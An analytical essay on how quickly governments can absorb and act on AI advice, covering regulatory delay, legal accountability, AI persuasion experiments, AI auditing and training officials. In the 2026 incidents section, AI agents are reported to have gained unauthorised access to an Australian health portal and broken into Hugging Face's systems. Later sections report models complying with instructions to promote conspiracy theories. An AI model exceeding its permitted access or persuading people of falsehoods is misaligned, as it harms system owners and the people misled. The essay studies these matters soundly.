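Silica is an extreme case, but the US Government Accountability Office calculated in 2012 that OSHA had taken more than seven years on average to issue a standard. The silica limit that OSHA adopted had been available for 42 years, so a lack of good advice does not explain the delay. OSHA had to do real work to show that employers could meet the limit, but it spent much of the time waiting for other people to respond.

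New legislation can be faster, but it can still take years. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act on 21 April 2021. The member states and the European Parliament reached a political agreement in December 2023, and the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its first bans applied from 2 February 2025, more than three years and nine months after the proposal. ChatGPT came out 19 months into this process. The proposal had no specific rules for general-purpose models like the one behind ChatGPT, so legislators had to add some along the way. Good advice can go out of date during a slow procedure, and institutions then have to redo part of the analysis.

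A finance ministry can usually find emergency funds for a cull, but a programme to subsidise air filters would probably have to wait for the annual budget. Farms would then need time to buy and install the filters.

### How much time faster analysis saves

Suppose it takes 100 days to get from a warning to action, and 30 of those days go on analysis. If an AI adviser does the analysis instantly, the other 70 days remain, so the whole process is only 100/70 = 1.43 times as fast. In general, if analysis takes up a fraction f of the time and AI makes it s times as fast, the speed of the whole is multiplied by

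1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If analysis takes 30 days of a 100-day process, an AI that does the analysis ten times as fast makes the whole process only 1.37 times as fast. Even instant analysis would make it only about 1.43 times as fast, because the other 70 days remain. Computer engineers call this limit Amdahl's law. To make the whole process ten times as fast, a government with instant analysis would also have to cut those 70 days to ten.

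The figure of 30 days is invented, and a defender of AI advice could say it is too low. Lawyers reading statutes and officials summarising consultation responses are also doing analysis. If AI could instantly do work that now takes 80 of the 100 days, the process would be five times as fast. Better analysis may also prevent a mistake that would have sent the proposal back to the start, a benefit the formula leaves out. Most of the remaining time is needed for people to read a proposal, object to it, vote on it and comply with it.

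### How governments act quickly

Some governments have shortened even these steps. The British government introduced its Coronavirus Bill on 19 March 2020. The House of Commons passed it in one day, 23 March, and it became law on 25 March, with 102 sections and 29 schedules.

This was possible partly because officials had already drafted much of the bill for an influenza pandemic. The opposition also supported it, so the government didn't have to bargain for votes. Parliament also limited the risk of a mistake, since most of the temporary powers would expire after two years and the Commons would vote every six months on whether to keep them.

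Ministers used a public health act from 1984 to make the lockdown regulations on 26 March 2020, and the Commons did not debate them until 4 May. Making the regulations therefore took only days, and the more harmful delay came before ministers decided to act.

Acting quickly led to mistakes. Prosecutors reviewed the first 44 charges under the Coronavirus Act and found that every one was wrong. The police had used powers meant for potentially infectious people without evidence that those they charged were infectious.

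OSHA can also act quickly in an emergency. On 9 September 2021 President Biden announced that large employers would have to make their staff get vaccinated against Covid-19 or take weekly tests. OSHA issued the standard 57 days later, without first asking for comments. On 13 January 2022 the Supreme Court blocked it, finding that OSHA had probably exceeded its authority. The silica rule had survived in court, but OSHA's haste was not the Court's main reason for blocking this one. The more basic problem, as in Denmark, was a lack of legal authority, which an emergency procedure does not provide.

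### What slow steps protect, and whom they harm

American courts can strike down a rule if the agency fails to give adequate reasons for it, so agencies spend much of their time building a written record. That record helped the silica rule survive in court. Without recorded reasons, people harmed by a decision have little to challenge.

Consultation helps to secure consent. Psychologists who study procedural justice have found that people accept unwelcome decisions more readily if they think the process was fair. This matters to the cabinet because farmers who distrust the cull may hide sick birds. Consultation can also correct errors. For example, a farmer might point out that the lorries collecting dead birds could spread the virus as they drive from farm to farm. An AI adviser might think of this too, but only the farmer knows which route the lorries take.

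Delay also harms people. OSHA estimated that the silica rule would eventually save more than 600 lives a year. At that rate, the delay from the White House review alone may have led to around 1,500 deaths, though most of them would come decades after the exposure.

Forethought gives the example of Covid-19 vaccines in the United States. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) held its key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine on 10 December 2020, almost a month after the companies announced their trial results and eight days after British regulators authorised the vaccine. Forethought suggests that the delay may have been because the FDA has to give at least 15 days' notice of such meetings. The notice period can't explain the whole month, part of which the FDA spent checking the data. Doses were also scarce, so earlier approval would not have protected everyone earlier. But Covid-19 was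 killing more than 2,000 Americans a day, so even a few days' delay was harmful.

Whether another step is worth the time depends on what it might reveal and what might happen in the meantime. Suppose again that the cull costs 2 billion and a pandemic costs 500 billion, and that a week's consultation has a 10% chance of showing that the cull is unnecessary. The consultation is then worth 0.2 billion on average. If waiting a week raises the chance of a pandemic by 0.1 percentage points, the delay costs 0.5 billion on average and the cabinet should act now. If waiting raises the chance by only 0.01 points, the delay costs 0.05 billion and the cabinet should consult. Waiting may also cause losses that can't be reversed, so an irreversible decision doesn't always deserve the slowest procedure.

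### Who answers for a decision taken on AI advice

Ministers could save a lot of time by accepting whatever an AI adviser recommends. If the adviser is excellent, this might even lead to the most accurate decisions. But the law may not allow it, because courts generally expect people who hold a power to exercise it themselves.

In *Lavender v Minister of Housing and Local Government* (1970), an English court overturned the housing minister's refusal to permit a gravel pit. He had refused because his policy was not to allow one on certain farmland while the agriculture minister objected. Parliament had given the decision to the housing minister, and he had in effect handed it to a colleague. A minister with a fixed policy of following an AI adviser would be open to the same challenge. She may give its advice great weight, but she must still be willing to consider departing from it.

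Courts have begun to ask what counts as a decision when a computer is involved. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a taxpayer relied on a computer-generated letter from the Australian tax office that seemed to say a lump sum would settle his debt. Two of the three judges held that the office had made no such decision, because no official had reached that conclusion in his own mind. The third judge thought the law should adapt to automated decisions.

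In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice considered a credit score that a German agency, SCHUFA, supplied to banks. European data protection law restricts decisions about individuals that rest solely on automated processing. SCHUFA argued that it only prepared the score and that the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it. Because the law covers decisions about individuals, it would not normally apply to a national cull. But the judgment shows that a court can treat advice as a decision if the recipient adds almost nothing to it.

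An organisation cannot easily pass the blame to a machine. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger who was refused a cheaper bereavement fare after the airline's chatbot misinformed him. The tribunal rejected the argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A government might be able to sue the supplier of its AI adviser, depending on the contract, but damages wouldn't undo the loss of the flocks. In a parliamentary system, the minister would still have to answer to parliament.

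A minister who wants to defend her decision should therefore record what the AI adviser recommended, what else she considered and why she made her choice. An AI can draft the record, but she must have done the thinking it describes. Some of the 70 days in the earlier example are for this work, and a faster adviser cannot remove them while a person is legally expected to decide.

### Response times in 2026

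Two incidents in 2026 give some idea of how fast governments now act when the problem is AI itself. In June an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks on its own, gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal while looking for information on the country's health spending. The portal holds statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. OpenAI called the access unintentional and found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records, according to ČT24's *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI*.

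| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June 2026 | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| August | OpenAI learns of the breach | – |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails the Australian government | 83 |
| 25 September | The government is already promising a tougher response | 98 |
| 10 November | The government accepts all 18 recommendations of a rapid review | 144 |
| 2027 | The government plans to put an AI bill to parliament | at least 196 |

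The dates of the breach and the email come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), and the September response from The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026). More than half of the 144 days passed before the government heard anything. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that OpenAI then wrote to a low-level public inbox, and Information Age reports that the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said that attackers used to take about two and a half years to exploit a newly found software weakness and now take about ten hours. If he is right, nine days is far too long for a serious warning to move through a government.

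An AI adviser that completed the review instantly would have saved at most the two months between the email and the government's reply to the review. The email would have come no sooner, and the bill would still have needed a place in parliament's timetable. The recommendations do address the delay before the email. One is that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, went further and announced that companies would have to report such incidents. The review may also lead to a criminal offence of failing to prevent an AI system from causing harm. HeadTopics reports that the agent had broken no existing law, so nobody was likely to answer for it in court.

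Albanese called the hack minor, and a government has no reason to treat a minor incident as urgently as a pandemic. Planning a bill for the year after the incident is quick compared with the EU's AI Act. The case is therefore a fair test of how information moved through the government, but it is weak evidence of how fast ministers could act in an emergency.

The United States had a more serious incident in July, when OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Senators sent OpenAI questions in September, two months later (ABC News, 2026, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*). One of them, Josh Hawley, set a deadline of 1 October for answers to 16 questions (Stanciuc, 2026, *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*). He chaired a hearing on 30 September. OpenAI's chief executive,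 Sam Altman, declined to attend (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*).

At the beginning of December, Congress was still working on a law. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act, which would expand safety incident reporting, and might go ahead without her Republican co-author. Members of both parties had also formed a caucus to assess AI incidents quickly and inform Congress's response. The caucus may help Congress understand the next incident sooner, but it can't pass a law by itself.

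The executive branch moved faster on another AI matter that autumn. On 29 October *The New York Times* published a report linking Megaspeed, a Singapore company that buys Nvidia's AI chips, to Chinese intelligence through a former executive. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued an interim rule to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips through data centres abroad. A week later, 25 days after the report, it put Megaspeed on its list of restricted companies. It could act quickly because export controls are exempt from most of the consultation that the silica rule went through. But its agents had spent months investigating Megaspeed before the case went to the Justice Department in late 2025. The department had the powers and much of the information a year earlier, and the main change in November 2026 was how much attention the company was getting.

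## Whether better AI removes the limits by itself

A capable AI could work on nearly every obstacle described so far. Someone who wants to leave research to future AI can therefore argue that better AI will remove the limits on using advice, just as it will remove the limits on producing it.

### The case for expecting the limits to disappear

Suppose the cabinet goes into the same Monday with a much better adviser. It noticed the outbreak early and has spent two weeks teaching the agriculture minister virology, with exercises. Each minister has a version of the analysis in familiar terms, so the finance minister reads about costs and the justice minister about legal powers. A rival company's model has challenged the analysis overnight, and the cabinet sees only the points still in dispute. The adviser has drafted the slaughter order, the compensation scheme and new slaughter contracts. It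 has also sorted the other thirty questions on the agenda by urgency.

Competition could remove the remaining limits, because if some governments use such advisers well, their rivals will have to copy them or fall behind. Ministers could also hand over whole classes of decision, such as how to respond to every farm outbreak, so they would not need to absorb advice about each one.

Parts of this already exist. For instance, *A superpersuasive autonomous policy debating system* (Roush, Gonier and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI system that argues both sides of a full competitive policy debate, and reports that expert debate coaches preferred the cases it built. But coaches judge skill at arguing, which is different from being right.

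### Teaching and translation

An AI tutor can address a minister's lack of background knowledge by finding out what she doesn't understand and setting exercises on exactly that, which no briefing paper does. But she still has to find time for the exercises in a diary full of half-hour appointments. And two weeks of lessons help only if somebody knew two weeks ahead which subject she would need.

Translation should help more quickly. A human gatekeeper has to give the whole cabinet the same explanation, while an AI can write a separate version for each reader. But ministers who read different versions may approve the cull with different understandings of it. A version for the finance minister that stresses costs may leave out a risk that the health minister considers decisive. The cabinet would still need one common text, and somebody who understands enough to check the versions against it.

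### What AI companies say about human knowledge

Cohen and Levinthal assumed that people do an organisation's learning. In *Minds and machines*, Pedota (2026) asks how their theory should change now that AI systems learn too. He first mapped the research on AI and how firms handle knowledge, to find the gaps in it. He then conducted 40 interviews of 60 to 90 minutes with technical and business staff at eight Italian companies that treat AI as a core asset. The companies each had fewer than 250 employees, and their work included ultrasound diagnosis, credit scoring and content generation.

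Pedota adds four components to absorptive capacity:

- Data heritage is all the data that a firm has accumulated, whatever the subject.
- Data absorption effort is the money, time and skill that a firm spends on collecting and managing data, which it could have spent on acquiring knowledge in the usual way.
- Virtualisation of tacit knowledge means storing in an AI model what experienced staff know but can't easily write down, so that their colleagues can use it.
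- Cognitive duality is the ability to combine knowledge of a field with knowledge of AI, usually by having the two kinds of expert work closely together.

The idea of data heritage supports the deferral argument. People learn most easily near what they already know, so an organisation that neglects a field can get locked out of it. Pedota argues that because AI systems find patterns statistically, more data of any kind can help them absorb knowledge in fields that are new to the firm. If he is right, a ministry that has fallen behind in virology might catch up partly by using AI, without first spending years training its staff.

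Cognitive duality suggests that human knowledge will still matter. According to Pedota, people who know the field have to specify what a system is for, notice odd results, and recognise when circumstances have changed so much that the system no longer fits. One company's chief technology officer warned that a company needs to be careful once it begins to trust its algorithm. Another company's head of innovation had not seen a deep-learning specialist in ten years who understood a business problem well enough to produce a disruptive innovation. But experts in the field often couldn't explain what they needed from AI.

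In the influenza case, suppose the adviser assumes that cats never enter poultry sheds, because the studies it relies on were done in sealed barns. The chief veterinary officer knows that cats wander through the sheds in her country, but she needs an AI specialist to test whether the recommendation depends on that assumption. Without her, the specialist would not know that the assumption is wrong.

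The interviews are weak evidence about governments. They show what people in these companies believe, but Pedota did not measure whether firms with more cognitive duality perform better, and he warns that his findings may not apply everywhere. The companies also sell AI services, so they have a reason to tell clients that the clients' own experts remain indispensable. Many of their systems repeatedly make the same kind of prediction, about loans or scans, whereas no cabinet has records of a thousand national culls from which a system could learn. Pedota first submitted the paper in July 2024, so much of the experience behind it probably predates today's models. His theory gives a plausible reason to keep experts as long as AI systems make mistakes that those experts can catch.

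### Winning assent

A better adviser might also get its advice followed just by being more persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of them, participants rated their support for a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI or human persuader, typically for 14 minutes, and rated their support again. The researchers didn't tell them whether they were talking to an AI or a person. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

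| Human persuaders | Points by which they shifted opinion, compared with the control group | Further points by which AI beat them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them spent eight hours with a coaching tool that showed what the AI would have said in their place. They still trailed the AI by 4.1 points.

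The AI seems to have won by saying more. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without the restriction, compared with 12 under it. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

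Participants were also very bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with how much participants felt the persuader had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were as strongly associated as accurate ones with participants feeling that they had learned a lot. This is a problem if ministers are to learn what they need to know from AI, because a minister's sense that she now understands the virus is poor evidence that she does.

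In the fourth experiment, participants could donate some of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, they gave 21 pence more after talking to an AI and 7 pence more after talking to a professional canvasser.

Most of the effect on opinions had faded when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which may not be a real effect. But a cabinet that decides soon after being persuaded would still be deciding while the effect is strongest. If the policy takes years to carry out, the fading is also a problem, because ministers may lose their enthusiasm halfway through.

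Ministers have more at stake than paid online participants, and they hear from colleagues they have known for years. But the AI's lead over human persuaders persisted among participants who knew more about the issue, at 5.4 points compared with 7.0 among those who knew less.

A persuasive adviser raises the uptake of bad advice as well as good. Let p be the share of its recommendations that are right, and u the share that the cabinet follows. Let G be the gain from following right advice and B the loss from following wrong advice. If the cabinet can't tell right advice from wrong, the average result per recommendation is

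u × (pG − (1 − p)B)

Greater persuasiveness raises u, which increases the average gain or loss from the advice. Suppose the adviser is right 90% of the time. If G and B are equal, the expression in brackets is 0.8G, and the cabinet gains by following the advice more often. If wrong advice does twenty times as much harm as right advice does good, the expression is −1.1G, and every increase in uptake makes things worse on average. The optimists are right to count persuasiveness as a benefit when the adviser is honest, rarely wrong, and does no more harm when wrong than good when right. But the cabinet has to know that it has such an adviser, and it can't learn that by talking to the adviser.

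### Correcting false beliefs

If AI persuaded people more easily of true things than of false ones, its persuasiveness would be much safer. Some experiments are encouraging. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, had 2,190 believers in conspiracy theories discuss them with GPT-4 Turbo, which offered evidence tailored to each person's beliefs. Belief fell by about 20%, and the effect lasted at least two months. But most participants still believed the theory afterwards, as the psychologist Robbie Sutton points out in Science News' *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone’s belief in conspiracy theories*.

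Old conspiracy theories have decades of published rebuttals, but a cabinet in an emergency has few settled facts. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) tested a situation closer to the cabinet's in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*. Within eleven days of the attempt to kill Donald Trump in July 2024 and of the killing of Charlie Kirk in September 2025, they recruited people who held conspiratorial views about the event. A conversation with an AI lowered belief by about 7 points out of 100 compared with an unrelated chat, and by about 6 points compared with reading a list of the known facts.

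Almost nothing was known about the man who shot at Trump when people discussed the shooting with the AI, and it relied less on evidence than it does when discussing older conspiracy theories. It more often advised caution while little was known, asked questions and pointed people to credible sources. An adviser that can calm speculation before the facts are known would be useful to a frightened cabinet. It is unclear whether the benefit lasts. One to two months later, the researchers found less conspiratorial thinking about a second attempt on Trump's life, but no detectable difference in beliefs about a mass shooting at a church in Michigan.

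The same method can also increase belief in conspiracy theories. For *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. An AI then argued for or against it. With a version of GPT-4o stripped of its safeguards, belief rose by 13.6 points when the AI argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it. The difference in size between the two effects may be due to chance. Participants who talked to the AI that promoted the theory rated its arguments more highly than those who talked to the AI that argued against it, and their trust in AI rose more. The ordinary version of GPT-4o was about as effective in both directions.

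Two of their findings are more hopeful. A second conversation that corrected the false claims lowered belief by 19.2 points, leaving it below its starting level. When the researchers told the ordinary model to use only accurate arguments, it became roughly two-thirds less effective at promoting conspiracies but remained about as effective at debunking them. One newer model, GPT-5.2, mostly argued against the conspiracy even when told to promote it, but Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 usually complied and raised belief by 16 to 23 points.

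A supplier can therefore build an adviser that is more persuasive when it is right. But this advantage came from the model's design and instructions, not from listeners' ability to recognise the truth. Jones and colleagues found an advantage for true answers only among people who were already confident in their own answers, and flattery was the tactic most associated with success in their experiments. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues found that promoting a conspiracy raised belief in it by about 11 points even in the most accurate quarter of conversations with unrestricted models, because carefully selected true statements can mislead. An instruction to be accurate helps least on questions such as the chance of a pandemic, where nobody yet knows the true answer and the cabinet most needs help.

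### When people stop listening

People who learn that AI can make a convincing case for anything may stop being convinced, and to some extent this is rational. A convincing argument is evidence for its conclusion only if it is easier to produce when the conclusion is true, so an AI's arguments become weaker evidence as it gets better at arguing for either side. Suppose a human lobbyist can convince a minister 80% of the time when he is right and 40% of the time when he is wrong. If the minister starts at even odds, finding his argument convincing should raise her confidence to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.4), or 67%. For an AI that can convince her 98% of the time when it is right and 95% of the time when it is wrong, the figure is 0.98 / (0.98 + 0.95), or 51%.

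There is little sign so far that people react in this way. Hackenburg and colleagues note that studies have not found that labelling messages as AI-generated makes them less persuasive. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues found that frequent users of AI were harder to persuade in either direction, but people who are hard to persuade may use AI differently.

A minister who ignored every persuasive argument would be safe from manipulation, but she would also miss the argument about influenza. She could not apply her rule only to AI, because officials increasingly write with it, and a memo from the chief veterinary officer may have gone through the same model. She could still give weight to an adviser's record or to a claim checked in a laboratory. If AI makes people distrust arguments, they will depend more on this kind of evidence, but there is very little of it for strategic questions.

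### One AI vouching for another

A government that can't judge its AI adviser doesn't solve the problem by asking a second AI to do it, because the government is no better at judging the second AI than the first. If it asks a third AI to check the second, it then has to judge the third.

Extra checkers also help less and less if they share blind spots, as models from different companies partly do. Suppose an adviser gives wrong advice 10% of the time, and half of the wrong advice rests on mistakes that every available model also makes. If an AI auditor catches 70% of the other half, the share of wrong advice falls from 10% to 6.5%. A second auditor, working independently, lowers it to about 5.5%. More auditors cannot bring it below 5%, and they may all approve the wrong advice that remains.

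The regress is not a problem if it ends in something that people can check for themselves. For example, if an auditor reports that a claim on page 12 has no source, a clerk can turn to the page and check. Checking an answer is often easier than finding it, so a weak auditor that people understand well can sometimes supervise a stronger adviser.

Debate between AIs relies on a similar hope, that lying convincingly is harder than exposing a lie. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) supports this for debates on subjective questions, using models whose prior beliefs the researchers had measured. The paper leaves open whether the pattern will hold for highly capable AI. A model can also believe what it argues and still be wrong. Debate may therefore be better at exposing an adviser that is misleading the cabinet than one that shares a mistake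 with its opponent.

Trusting a human expert also means trusting whoever vouches for the expert. The minister trusts the vet because of a professional body that she can't assess either. That trust ultimately rests on generations of owners seeing their animals recover after vets treated them. AI auditors could build a similar record on questions with checkable answers, so this limit should shrink over time for routine work. It will shrink much more slowly for decisions that a government makes only once.

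### Paperwork, queues and rivals

The optimists' case looks strongest for drafting. The Danish government announced its mink cull without the legal power to carry it out, and an AI that checked the statutes might have caught this within minutes. An AI adviser could also prepare the order, the compensation forms and the answers to likely objections before ministers meet. But opponents will have AI too. Farmers' lawyers could use it to file longer and better objections at almost no cost, and consultation may take longer than before because the agency has to answer them.

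An AI that ranked questions for the cabinet would save ministers time. But if it ranked poultry influenza thirty-first, the cabinet might never discuss it, and nobody would notice the omission until people fell ill. Human officials can already keep issues from ministers in this way. An AI would probably rank most questions better than they do, but if many governments used the same model, they could all overlook the same threat.

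Competition pushes firms to decide well because bad decisions lose money. Pedota expects AI to strengthen this pressure, since firms that start early accumulate data and skills that make their next steps easier. Governments are under less pressure, and competition rewards only what rivals can see. If a neighbouring country culls its flocks within two days, the cabinet can see that its neighbour acted faster, but not whether the cull was wise. Governments trying to keep up may therefore learn to follow AI advice quickly without learning when to follow it. In a military crisis, a government that stops to check the advice may even lose to one that doesn't.

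### Delegating whole classes of decision

Suppose the cabinet lets an AI system decide how to respond to every farm outbreak, up to 10 million in compensation each time. Ministers no longer have to find time for each case or understand its virology.

Delegation also produces a track record. A government that handles 300 outbreaks a year has one within a year, whereas a track record on national culls might take half a century. Officials can compare regions, look for patterns in the mistakes, and take the power back if the results are poor. Delegation therefore works best for decisions that are frequent, similar and individually small, which are the decisions least like strategic ones. Even with these, the system may repeat one mistake 300 times before anybody recognises it.

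The decision to delegate is itself strategic. Ministers have to choose which cases the system handles, what it should aim for and when it must refer a case back to them. They also have to say in general terms how much a farmer's livelihood counts against a small chance of a pandemic, which may be harder than deciding about one farm. They could ask the AI to recommend these terms, but they would then face all the same problems of judging its advice, on a question with much larger consequences. Where the law requires a minister to exercise a power herself, she can't delegate it without new legislation.

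Taking a power back may also be harder in practice than it is in law. After five years, the officials who used to handle outbreaks will have retired or moved on, and their successors will never have managed one. A cabinet that suspected the system had made a mistake would then need the system's help to investigate.

### Which limits fade, and when

Hard-to-follow technical explanations, invented references, slow drafting and the shortage of people who can search a literature all look like temporary limits. AI already does much of the explaining, drafting and searching, and it is improving quickly. Governments can speed up security approvals and procurement whenever they choose, and better AI products will increase the pressure on them to do so.

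Better AI makes honest persuasion and trustworthy auditing possible, but does not ensure either. The experiments on conspiracy theories show that a supplier can build a model that resists promoting falsehoods, but that several leading suppliers had not done so.

Other limits depend little on how capable the adviser is. Unique decisions will still give almost no feedback, people will still disagree about aims, and a minister whose career depends on the farmers will still have a reason to resist. Forethought expects that even with superintelligent advisers, institutions will make good decisions only as fast as human thinking and their own schedules allow. Delegating decisions entirely to AI would remove that delay, but humans would lose the control they keep by taking the time to decide.

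Even a temporary limit can do lasting harm if governments face an irreversible choice while it lasts. Suppose choices on the scale of the cull come at random, once every five years on average, and governments need three years to learn to use AI advice well. The chance that they face at least one such choice before then is 1 − e^(−3/5), or about 45%. If AI made such choices come ten times as often and governments also learned ten times as fast, the chance would still be 45%. But if learning still took three years, governments would face six such choices on average before they were ready, and the chance of at least one would be over 99%.

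Institutions founded in such a period could last a very long time. Forethought imagines the last century happening ten times as fast. The United Nations, the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank, NATO and the group that became the European Union would then all have formed in under eight months. Governments still work within the rules that the founders of these institutions wrote. If governments had learned to use an AI adviser only in the ninth month, the adviser would have come too late to help draft those rules.

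## Building and testing the capacity beforehand

A government that needs years to learn to use AI advice can start before the advice is very good. Six measures are open to it now, and the later ones depend on people whom the earlier ones prepare:

1. Train a broad group of officials instead of relying on one gatekeeper.
2. Pair subject experts with AI specialists.
3. Give a standing unit the right to raise questions that nobody has asked.
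4. Keep scored records of advice from people and from AI.
5. Agree in advance which evidence triggers which action.
6. Prepare emergency procedures that have end dates.

Nobody has tested the whole list, and the evidence is much better for some items than for others.

### Training officials

Some of the best evidence that training changes what officials do comes from Pakistan. Mehmood, Naseer and Chen (2021), in *Training Policymakers in Econometrics*, worked with the academy that trains the country's deputy ministers, officials who enter through an exam that about 200 of 15,000 candidates pass each year. By lottery, some deputy ministers received a textbook on telling causes from correlations and others received a self-help book. Both groups watched lectures by their book's author, wrote two graded essays and discussed the book in a workshop.

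Months later, the officials who had studied causes scored 0.5 to 0.8 standard deviations higher in national exams on research methods and public policy. Each official also chose between deworming schoolchildren and building school computer labs, then chose again after reading a summary of a randomised trial of deworming. Among those with the training, the share choosing deworming rose from 40% to 80%. Officials without the training did not respond to the trial.

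The summary described a genuine trial, so this result shows that trained officials followed good evidence, but not that they would have rejected bad evidence. The training also halved what officials would pay for correlational studies. Valuing such studies less could do harm in the influenza case, where nobody can run a trial of national culls and ministers have to rely on observational data.

Shorter courses have some effect too. *Increasing Demand for Evidence in Policymaking* (Pereira and Zelizer) reports a randomised trial of a half-day course for local elected officials in Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. The course improved the officials' statistical literacy and increased their demand for evidence, but it also led them to think academic partners were harder to find.

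Officials also need to practise catching a machine's mistakes. In 2000 Linda Skitka and colleagues reported that training about automation bias made people less likely to follow a machine's wrong instruction, but no less likely to miss a problem the machine had not flagged. Such training might therefore help an official reject a false claim in a brief, but not notice that the brief leaves out something important. In the same study, two-person crews did no better than people working alone. In 2008 Bahner, Hüper and Manzey found that people who had experienced failures of an automated system during training checked it more carefully afterwards, although they were still somewhat complacent.

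On-screen warnings are cheaper but seem to do less. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises an experiment in which 400 people saw a permanent disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, or advice that only hinted at the answer. Each method reduced overreliance in at least some settings, but they generally failed to improve appropriate reliance, which *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines as the ability to tell correct AI advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias in medicine and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations.

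A week's training for forty officials takes 200 working days, or roughly one person's working year, and the government has to repeat it as people leave. The forty should come from many ministries, because nobody knows which ministry will face the next question. Their training should differ, since Cohen and Levinthal recommend that colleagues' knowledge overlap only enough for them to understand one another. The most likely failure is a course that teaches officials the vocabulary of AI and makes them more confident but gives them no practice in finding errors.

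### Pairs, and a unit that speaks first

An institution can get cognitive duality, the combination of subject knowledge and AI knowledge, by pairing a subject expert with an AI specialist, without having to find one person who has both. There is little direct evidence for pairing, but studies of industry support it indirectly. Cohen and Levinthal cite research finding that the speed of product development depended strongly on links between people working on different stages, and that a unit that simply handed its design to the next tended to run into trouble. A ministry that sends a question to a central AI office and gets a brief back a day later is relying on this kind of handover.

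An expert with access to an AI tool may still need to work with someone who understands it. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a randomised study in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, even though the model did well by itself.

The cost is a second salary for a kind of specialist that governments already struggle to hire. The arrangement fails when the pair becomes a new gatekeeper whose reasoning nobody else can follow, or when the specialist leaves. Japanese firms partly remedied this by moving research staff into marketing and manufacturing, often for several years. A vet who spent six months in the AI office could cover for an absent specialist, at least for a while.

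An AI adviser usually answers only the question it is asked. A standing unit can address this weakness by attacking plans and assumptions, as red teams do in armies and intelligence agencies. Charles Schwenk's 1990 review of experiments with managers and students found that they made better decisions when somebody argued against an expert's recommendation than when they only received it. But Charlan Nemeth and colleagues reported in 2001 that groups produced more and better ideas in response to a person who really disagreed than to one who was playing the part. The unit should therefore include people who have actually reached different conclusions.

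Even a war game with a real opponent is a poor test if the organisers can overrule him. In Millennium Challenge, a war game the American armed forces ran in 2002, the retired Marine general Paul Van Riper commanded the enemy side and sank much of the American fleet at the start. The organisers refloated the ships and restricted what he could do, and he gave up his command. Red teams can also be wrong. In 1976 a group of outside experts known as Team B, several of them chosen for their hawkish views, reviewed the CIA's estimates of Soviet strength and judged them too low. Many of Team B's own estimates later proved too high.

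A small unit would cost five salaries, but it would also take up ministers' time. In the earlier queue example, a cabinet can settle five major questions a week and receives four, so each takes a week on average. If the unit adds one question a fortnight, the average rises to 1 / (5 − 4.5), or two weeks. The number of questions the unit may raise unasked should therefore be limited, and ministers should have to reply in writing to each question within that number.

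### Records, triggers and end dates

A scored record compares what advisers said with what happened. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the chief veterinary officer gives an 80% chance that the virus will reach a neighbouring region within a month, and it does, she scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. An AI adviser that said 60% scores 0.16, and the lower score is better.

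Officials should write down their own forecast before they see the AI's, and record their final one too. Otherwise nobody can tell later who was right, or apply the override rule, which depends on how often officials reject right and wrong advice. Keeping score takes minutes per forecast, and people can improve at forecasting quickly. In 2016 Welton Chang and colleagues reported that less than an hour's training improved forecasters' Brier scores by 6% to 11% in a four-year tournament. The most common way to make a record misleading is to forecast only easy events. A government also makes too few strategic decisions to score, so it has to score the short-range claims those decisions depend on.

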